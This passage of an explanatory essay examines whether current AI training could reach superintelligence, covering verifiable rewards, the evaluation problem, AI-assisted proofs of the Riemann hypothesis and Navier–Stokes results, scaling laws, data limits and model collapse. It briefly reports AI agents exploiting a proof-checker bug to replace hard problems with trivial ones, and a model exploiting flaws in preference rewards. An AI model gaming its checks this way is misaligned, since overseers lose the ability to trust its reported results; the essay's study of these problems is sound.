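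Silver and Sutton propose using measurements as rewards outside mathematics. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. Yue and colleagues did not find new reasoning in the models they tested, but they suggest that longer interaction with an environment might produce it.

A measurement is rarely the goal itself. Some drugs lower a person's heart rate without making them healthier, and training a system only to lower heart rate would reward it for choosing those drugs anyway. Silver and Sutton suggest combining several measurements and adjusting the mixture based on user feedback. That would help with mistakes the user can notice.

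### The evaluation problem

A system that learns by trial and error needs a score that stays reliable as the system improves. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and list it among the main obstacles between AGI and superintelligence. If the score is unreliable, progress may stall, or the system may get better at exploiting the score's flaws. Go avoids this problem because counting the points is equally easy at any level of play, including superhuman play.

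Formal proofs come closest to Go because a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step by fixed rules, and it can confirm a proof that no person would have found. The result still depends on people stating the right theorem and on the checker having no bugs. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents used such a bug to replace hard problems with trivial ones. Code is harder to judge because a program can pass every test and still fail on cases the tests' author didn't think of.

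In biology, experiments can give a trustworthy answer even when the idea being tested is beyond any human expert. But the answer may take months or years, and each experiment gives few results to learn from. Feedback on strategy is even harder to get, because a government or company usually makes a major decision only once, and nobody can replay it to see what another choice would have done. In ethics, people do not agree on what a correct answer would be, so human judgement is the only available reward, and training on it favours whatever the judges approve of.

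Human judges might still be useful for systems that surpass them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a version of this by replacing the human judge with a weak model. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They measured how much of the gap in ability survived:

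$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

A strong model can outperform the weak model that teaches it. PGR (performance gap recovered) is 0 if the strong model only matches its teacher and 1 if the teacher's mistakes don't lower its performance. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% with a method that encouraged it to make confident predictions.

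But the results were particularly poor on reward modelling, the task of predicting which answers people prefer. Training would depend on this task wherever no program can check the answer. The experiment may also have been easier than the real problem, because GPT-4's pretraining data included plenty of human-level work, while there are no written examples of superhuman performance on most tasks.

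Genewein and colleagues consider two ways to score AI systems that are above human level. The systems could generate new tests, for example by competing with each other or setting each other problems. That would supply plenty of feedback, but nobody knows how to make such tests measure general ability. Developers could instead judge systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress. These goals are closer to what people want, but successes are rare and slow to confirm.

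### Whether skills carry over

The evaluation problem would matter less if training on mathematics and code also made models better at everything else. The results so far are mixed. DeepSeek's first model, which learned only from checkable reasoning tasks, did well on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. But those questions also have definite answers, and the model was weak at writing and at answering open-ended questions. DeepSeek improved those skills by adding other kinds of training, including rewards from models that predict human preferences. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 steps because the model tended to exploit their flaws when trained on them for longer.

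*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared more than 20 models trained for reasoning. Most models that improved at mathematics did not improve as much in other areas. In a more controlled test, the researchers trained one model on mathematics alone in different ways. Reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over to other kinds of task, whereas fine-tuning on written solutions often damaged the model's general abilities. This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, but the other tasks were scored benchmarks, so they provide little evidence about judgement in areas where nobody can score the answer reliably.

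Even when a task's answers can be checked, it can be hard to tell whether a model has a general skill or is just familiar with the test. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) finds that after reinforcement learning, a model's solutions are more alike on problems it trained on than on new ones. It also notes that developers often release a finished model without the base model or the training problems, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a high score came from problems the model had already practised.

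## Where AI already exceeds human experts and where it does not

Unsolved problems test whether a model can go beyond its training data better than benchmarks do, because the data can't contain a solution that nobody has found. In the second half of 2026, AI systems helped solve several famous problems in mathematics. The most important result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026. He worked with an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's language model.

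### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger, and since 1896 mathematicians have been able to prove that a simple formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The estimate is right on average, but the true count wanders above and below it. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann had linked the size of this error to what is now the Riemann zeta function, and in particular to its zeros, the inputs for which the function equals zero. The inputs are complex numbers, which have two parts and correspond to points on a plane. Some "trivial" zeros fall at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others lie on one line, where the first part of the number is exactly 1/2. If so, the estimate is very accurate:

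$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{1}{8\pi}\sqrt{x}\,\log x \qquad (x \geq 2657)$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is the estimate. About 37.6 billion primes are below one trillion, and the formula limits the estimate's error at that point to about 1.1 million.

Computers had confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on the line, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains, but they cannot check infinitely many. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. Few people expected a proof soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further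 Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

Alpöge built on a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 to prove a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials replace whole numbers. The method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ roots, counting repeats, so if it has a root repeated $m$ times at each of $N$ solutions, $N$ is at most $D/m$. Showing that a root repeats involves taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

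Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". By Alpöge's account, he had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for whole numbers. There, a chain of theta lifts, transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, replaced repeated roots. Claude then proposed the length of the chain, which was $\sqrt{X}$ links for a weighted count of the primes up to $X$, or 1,000 links if $X$ were a million. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of contributions from Claude that amazed him.

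The only evidence for this division of labour is Alpöge's own account, and he admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he warned his description of those parts, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He also works for the company that sells Claude and made the announcement the day after its stock-market debut, although he rejected any cynical reading of the timing. These are reasons to be cautious about how much credit Claude deserves, but they don't affect whether the proof is correct.

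### What the computer check establishes

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean rather than a conventional paper. He said an ordinary-language version ran to more than 250,000 pages and was unreadable. The page count may be unreliable, since IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologised for a joke about it.

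Lean works in two stages. A large program translates what the author wrote into a minimal logical language, and then a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. An error in the large program can't make an invalid proof pass, because the kernel checks whatever comes out of it. A week before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* goes through them for this one:

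- **Is the statement the right one?** Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it is the famous theorem. Alpöge used a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Other people had written it for a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither he nor Claude could have made the problem easier by misstating it.
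- **Does the code compile?** All 175,187 modules did. Andrew Sutherland at MIT rebuilt the project on an isolated machine and got an identical file.
- **Does it prove exactly that statement?** A comparison tool confirmed that it does. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden extra assumption.
- **Does it exploit a bug in Lean?** AI agents have exploited a bug in a proof checker before, as Genewein and colleagues describe. But several checkers written separately from one another accepted this proof, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them.

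On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the theorem statement and the proof as correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed the announcement, which reads in part, "We have full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct." According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Some repeat checks were still running the next day, but the completed ones had found no errors.

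The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that the check doesn't automatically extend to wider families, although Alpöge expects the method to work for some of them. More importantly, Lean shows only that a theorem follows from the axioms, not why it is true, whether the ideas in the proof are new or who thought of them.

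### What mathematicians make of it

Buzzard, who took part in the verification, says that mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what the proof is. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that it could take them months or years to find out. From a first look, Jonathan Keating of Oxford thinks the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from an earlier AI proof, which combined many familiar ideas to reach a weaker result. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of the new proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques.

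The answer would help show whether the abstraction barrier, a supposed limit on forming new concepts, is real. In March 2026, Tao had said he was fairly sure that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two existing areas. A new type of mathematics would be strong evidence against the barrier, but a new connection would not, because a model could make it by recombining what people already knew. The proof can't settle the question until somebody understands it.

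It's also unclear how far beyond human reach the result was. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, said in Gulf News' *Claimed proof of Riemann Hypothesis could qualify for $1 million prize* that he did not think any human was about to find this proof. But on the day it was announced, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof that takes a different approach. He had worked on it without AI for almost 12 years, while Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a newspaper report in which Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, calls Masullo's proof credible and without major gaps, though Masullo says it isn't fit for publication. If his approach works, AI was faster than a human mathematician but wasn't needed to solve the problem.

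Conrad also called it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award him the prize. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, points out that the institute wrote these rules before AI could do such work.

### Navier–Stokes and the October results

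Two months earlier, on 8 September, OpenAI had claimed a solution to another Millennium problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids move. The question is whether an idealised fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. OpenAI said an internal model had proved that a fluid starting at rest can blow up if an outside force pushes it.

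The effort used about 10,000 AI agents and cost $15 million, according to Business Today, which cites The Guardian. Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports that it took 88 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, together they did about 100 years of continuous work. No university could assemble 10,000 equally skilled specialists for four days, but AI agents can be copied, an advantage that Genewein and colleagues describe.

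The Clay Institute's official wording allows a proof of blowup to use an outside force. But Scientific American explains that many experts imagine the problem without one, and some may feel OpenAI used a loophole. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. On 11 September the institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be unhurried. OpenAI's proof has a Lean version, but mathematicians have less confidence in it than in the Riemann proof, according to a BBC report summarised in Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

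Credit for the result is also disputed. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the underlying method of forcing a fluid to blow up. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were using it too, with help from AI, and published results on related equations hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that the pair kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the work before publication, and said that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system through training. OpenAI took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its agents were working on a problem that people had already brought close to a solution.

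On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge went further and posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no outside force. Nobody could fully check it because they had not yet released numerical data needed for a key step.

On 6 October, OpenAI also published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), many with Lean proofs. Counts of the results range from more than 350, in Roberts's *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'*, to 706, in Understanding AI. The results include the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which confines the zeros to a narrower band around Riemann's line than mathematicians could already prove. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said that a human who had done this would have immediately received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. However, OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain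 errors, and some of the papers later needed correction or withdrawal.

### How often the systems fail

Announcements of solved problems don't show how many attempts failed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave models a fixed budget to work on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The best model solved two, or about 3%.

This shows that success on a famous problem is a poor guide to how a model will do on an arbitrary one. Companies can choose problems that look promising, spend millions of dollars on them and announce only the successes. For a research laboratory with a particular question and a limited budget, the 3% is probably more relevant, although it could soon be out of date. The result doesn't show that the models are worse than mathematicians, who hadn't solved any of the 68.

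The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as a favourable choice than earlier successes, which might have been on problems that happened to be easy for AI. Nobody selected it after seeing which problems AI could solve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argues that people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other result. Still, one success is little evidence of how often the same method would work on other problems of similar difficulty.

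### Measures outside mathematics

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives two scores for Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

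The foundation considers 62.7% the fair figure for comparing models because every developer's model gets the same harness. The higher score better shows what a complete system can do, since users will have the extra software too. Neither score shows greater-than-human ability, but the improvement since March makes it risky to assume a current weakness is permanent.

METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures how long a task can be before a model usually fails. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

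$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

- $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task.
- $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing it.
- $h$ is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which its chance is 50%.
- $\beta$ sets how quickly the model's chance falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, a horizon of 20 hours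 fits the data about as well as one of 100 hours.

A long horizon also doesn't mean that a model is reliable. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.7, a model with a 50% chance of success on 16-hour tasks would have at least an 80% chance only on tasks of about 2.2 hours or less. Few clients would keep an expert who failed half of all two-day assignments, unless they could easily tell which ones had failed.

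Like mathematics, these tests mostly involve work with a clear measure of success. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult questions written by specialists, each with a known answer. Tests of computer use usually involve tasks such as editing a spreadsheet, and a program checks the result. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can decide which research question matters or explain an idea well. Mathematicians have complained that AI systems explain their proofs badly, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

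### Whether these systems are only tools

The Riemann proof shows that current methods can produce AI that exceeds human experts in at least one field, assuming that Anthropic trained the unreleased Claude in broadly the same way as its other models. According to Alpöge, Claude supplied steps that an expert in the field could not have supplied himself. Current methods could still be limited to human level in areas where nobody can check the answer, and exceeding experts in a single field is far short of superintelligence.

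Some mathematicians resist calling the AI the discoverer. Nestor Guillen of New York University said that Alpöge's account shows AI working "more like a tool", and Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a fast horse. People chose the problem in each of these cases and supplied much of the approach to the hardest ones. Alpöge planned to adapt Stepanov's proof, and the Navier–Stokes work built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method.

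A tool can have abilities that its user lacks. No jockey can run as fast as a horse, and Alpöge hasn't yet mastered some of the mathematics in his own proof. Calling Claude a tool means that people set its goals, which doesn't limit its ability to achieve them.

A model can also sometimes choose its own approach. In August 2026, Anthropic described how Claude had improved a long-standing result about the zeros of the zeta function after being asked to work on the full Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself check its work, while the staff did little more than encourage it. The result was much less important than the later proof, and Maynard saw no way to get from it to the full hypothesis. Claude's work is evidence that a model can direct its own search, but not yet that it can find the right approach to a problem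 as hard as the Riemann hypothesis without help.

The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes a different objection from the mathematician Eugenia Cheng. She compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement for helicopters but have nothing to do with mountaineering. Her objection is reasonable if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, but it is weaker in medicine, where a treatment that works is valuable even if nobody fully understands how the system found it. However, medicine has no equivalent of Lean, so people would still have to test the treatment on patients.

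## Whether more computing power and data are enough

Language models have improved largely because developers trained bigger networks on more text with more computing power. Whether this approach could lead to superintelligence depends on how much each further increase improves the models and how long developers can keep making them.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it learned from. Researchers find one by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this with more than 400 models and popularised the following form:

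$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $L$ is the loss, the model's average error at predicting the next token. If the model gave the correct token a probability of $p$, its error on that token is $-\ln p$, which is zero if the model was certain and grows as $p$ falls.
- $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.
- $D$ is the number of tokens the model trains on.
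- $E$ is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody's next word is fully predictable.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra error from the network's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra error from limited data. Researchers choose $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit the results.

Training takes computing power roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to trade model size ($N$) against training data ($D$). Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It outperformed Gopher, which was trained with the same computing power but had four times as many parameters and about a fifth as much training text.

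Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that the published constants fitted the results poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots on a published graph and refitted the formula, which gave $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

The table below applies this version to Chinchilla, then multiplies both $N$ and $D$ by ten at each step, which takes 100 times as much computing power. The last column converts the loss into the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token.

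| Computing power | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 15.2% |
| 10,000 times as much | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.848 | 15.8% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.817 | 16.2% |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.088 and the second by only 0.039. More parameters can't make up for a lack of data. According to the formula, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892, slightly worse than the model in the second row. The losses in the later rows are rough estimates, because the standard error on $E$ alone is 0.03.

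### Why the loss doesn't reveal abilities

Despite these diminishing returns, a small drop in loss can accompany a large improvement in ability, because the loss is an average over every token and most tokens have little to do with difficult reasoning. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on spotting a mistake in a calculation. If training raised the probability the model assigns to those tokens from 1% to 90%, the model would have gained a valuable skill, but its loss would fall by less than 0.0005.

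It's also hard to predict which abilities a lower loss will bring. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%) as the loss fell. On the rest, performance jumped suddenly, rose and fell, got worse or showed no clear trend. Some sudden jumps may come from the scoring, since an all-or-nothing test gives no credit for a nearly correct solution.

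*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even when they differ in size and design. A developer can therefore still use the loss to tell that one model will be better than another, without knowing what the better model will be able to do. No scaling law gives a value of $L$ at which a model becomes able to discover a drug.

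### How fast computing power is growing

Genewein and colleagues measure growth in effective compute, which treats a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra hardware. If a new algorithm needs only a third of the computation to get the same result, effective compute triples. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

The first number is the growth in computing power per dollar, the second is the growth in spending on hardware, and the third is the improvement in algorithms. They round the result down to 10, which would mean a 100,000-fold increase in five years.

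They say each factor is uncertain, though hardware progress is perhaps the least uncertain. One estimate they cite puts algorithmic progress at about 6 times a year instead of 3, which would raise the total to 22.5 times a year. If algorithmic progress stayed at 3 and spending stopped growing, the total would fall to 4.5 times a year. Over five years, the lower total compounds to about 1,800 times and the higher one to about 5.8 million times, so small disagreements about the yearly rate lead to very different forecasts.

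Fast growth in effective compute also does not guarantee fast progress. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth every year produces only one step a year.

### The supply of human text

The raw computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year. If developers followed Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, they would double both model size and the amount of training text every year. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the amount of text on the web grows by only about 3% a year.

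In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text (range: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected developers to have used all of it by some time between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 the same team had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They changed the forecast after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages work as well as books and papers, and that training models on the same text more than once is useful.

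*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that training a model on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training it on new text, but that the benefit of further repetition falls quickly. With too much repetition, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by using a much stronger penalty on large weights, which discourages memorisation, and by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that, with unlimited computing power, these methods would match the usual approach with about a fifth of the data. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the estimated supply of text, but they found similar reductions when they repeated the tests with more data. Even if the result held at full scale, a fivefold reduction would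 offset little more than two years of growth in data use for developers who double their data every year.

Developers could also keep enlarging models without adding data. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could be equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in computing power before progress levels off. They think progress after 2030 will need new methods, though they expect researchers to find them.

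Reinforcement learning is already one such method, since it uses problems with checkable answers instead of more human text. The limited supply of human text is therefore a serious problem for pretraining but not necessarily for AI progress.

### Training on model output

Another way to get more text is to have models write it. This risks model collapse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. When each model learns from the previous model's output, rare things gradually disappear. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease. If a model that has learned this frequency writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none will mention the disease. If none do, a new model trained only on those documents won't learn about it, and neither will any of its successors.

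*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that model collapse is inevitable if models train only on generated data, and that a large enough share of real data can prevent it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found no collapse when researchers added generated data to the original human data instead of replacing it. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work suggesting that adding data in this way only delays collapse, and that each generation may need some new human data.

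Generated text can be useful in moderation. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared mixtures of web pages and generated text. Models eventually did better than they did on web pages alone when a third of the data was generated in the style of textbooks, but worse when two thirds was. The study tested only one round of generation, so it provides little evidence about what happens after many rounds.

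A better reply to the worry about collapse is that developers can choose which of a model's outputs to train on. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from its own games and kept improving because the rules of Go determined who had won. Genewein and colleagues suggest a similar approach for language models, in which one model uses extra computing power to improve its answers and the next model learns from the best ones. A proof checker or a laboratory experiment can add information that the model didn't have. Without a reliable check, the evaluation problem returns, and a model may just reinforce its own mistakes.

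### Money, chips and energy

Of the three trends in effective compute, spending looks the hardest to sustain. For example, if developers spent $400 billion on hardware this year and multiplied that by 2.5 every year, they would be spending about $39 trillion in five years, roughly a third of what the world economy now produces. Spending growth will therefore have to slow within a few years, although spending could stay very high.

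Genewein and colleagues point out that AI may earn enough to pay for some of this growth, and that better hardware and algorithms would keep lowering costs. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls by at least three quarters each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Existing abilities will therefore probably become cheap, but developers may still be unable to afford to train models with new ones.

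Scaling also faces physical obstacles. Training uses many thousands of chips that have to exchange data constantly, and as models grow, the chips may spend more time waiting for data than calculating. Data centres also need land, water and large amounts of electricity. Genewein and colleagues regard all of these as open questions. Hardware costs could become the main limit if progress comes mainly from scale, but they may matter little if it comes mainly from better algorithms.

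### Learning that stops after training

Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training. The model can use information from its current conversation, but it doesn't learn from its work as an employee would. Researchers call this missing ability continual learning. Continuing to train the model isn't enough, because neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

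People also learn from far less experience than AI systems do. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its writer learned to drive in about 50 hours of practice. Waymo's self-driving system, which does learn from experience, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation.

Developers partly compensate by letting models search documents and keep notes. This works well for facts but less well for skills, which are hard to write down. When AI researchers in the 1970s tried to turn doctors' knowledge of bacterial infections into written rules, the rules similarly left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words.

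A developer can also train the next model on records of what the last one did, so that each new model improves on the last even though no single model improves once it is trained. That may be enough if a new model comes out every few months and the work is similar for many users. It is less useful to a laboratory whose methods nobody else uses. Genewein and colleagues treat continual learning as an unsolved problem that researchers may be able to fix without abandoning the current approach.

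### The universal-prediction argument

The main theoretical reason to expect current training to go far comes from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It considers every computable hypothesis $\mu$ about what is producing the data, and averages their predictions:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_{\mu} w_\mu\, \mu(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}), \qquad w_\mu \propto 2^{-K(\mu)}\, \mu(x_{1:t})$$

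Here $x_{1:t}$ is the data so far and $x_{t+1}$ is the next symbol. The weight $w_\mu$ is large if the hypothesis $\mu$ is simple, meaning its Kolmogorov complexity $K(\mu)$ is low, and if it gave the data so far a high probability.

For example, suppose the data so far are 010101. One hypothesis, which takes 10 bits to describe, is that the pattern continues forever. Another, which takes 20 bits, is that it continues for 1,000 symbols and then changes to all zeros. Both fit the data, but the simpler one gets $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as much weight.

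An ideal predictor would make the fewest possible prediction errors, averaged over all computable environments with simpler ones counting for more. Adding a planner that uses its predictions to choose actions gives AIXI, an ideal agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues cite work showing that the predictor alone could in principle do most of what AIXI does. Because pretraining also rewards accurate prediction over a very wide range of material, they suggest that a large enough language model could approximate the ideal predictor, and that developers could then add planning to it.

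The argument gives a good reason to train for prediction, but it doesn't show that today's networks will get close to the ideal. Nobody can compute Solomonoff induction exactly, and brute-force approximations need enormous increases in computing power for small gains. Genewein and colleagues call the argument incomplete and inconclusive.

The choice of data also matters, because a perfect predictor of human text would reproduce people's mistakes even if it contained an excellent model of the world. Developers would need another method, such as low-temperature sampling or reinforcement learning, to get better-than-human answers from it.

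It's also unclear how reliably prediction leads to a good model of the world. The publication Transformer describes two experiments with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In one, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. In the other, a model predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but its internal map was full of impossible streets. Such a model could fail badly if a closed road required a new route.

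### What the sceptics predicted

In early 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that AI would not reach human level "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). More than three quarters of respondents to a survey by an association of AI researchers also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI (Barfield 2025, *Startups and academics clash*).

LeCun thinks predicting every word or pixel wastes effort on details that don't matter. He wants systems to predict a simplified description of what will happen next and to learn from the results of their own actions. A robot using one such model learned to move objects it had never seen. But these systems are at an early stage. The head of Odyssey, a company that builds models of this general kind, compared current models to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

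By late 2026, language models have achieved much more than LeCun's view would suggest, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That doesn't refute his prediction, because their abilities are still uneven and developers also added reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Nobody has really tested what scaling alone would have done.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and says that the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His claim has held up fairly well. Much of the recent progress came from new training methods, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs. But the new methods also use enormous amounts of computing power, and Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. Sutskever's claim is also hard to prove wrong,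 since almost any advance will involve both research and big computers.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the bolder claim in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that neural networks reason unreliably and need to be combined with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. Progress since then has been much faster than the title suggests. His point about reliability has held up better, because models still fail unpredictably on long tasks. Mathematicians also trust the Riemann proof because Lean, a symbolic program, checked every step. This somewhat supports combining the two approaches, although Lean only checked the reasoning and didn't come up with it.

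The optimists' predictions are also hard to score. In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. 2026 is nearly over and researchers don't agree that any system qualifies, but that doesn't prove Amodei wrong, because he said only that it could happen. Demis Hassabis is more cautious. He thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, but gives about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

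Both sides have a financial interest in the answer. Predictions of imminent AGI help companies raise money for data centres, while LeCun's new company has raised more than $1 billion to develop an alternative. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggests a more innocent reason for the split between companies and universities: people who believe in the current methods are more likely to choose to work on them.

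### What counts as current training

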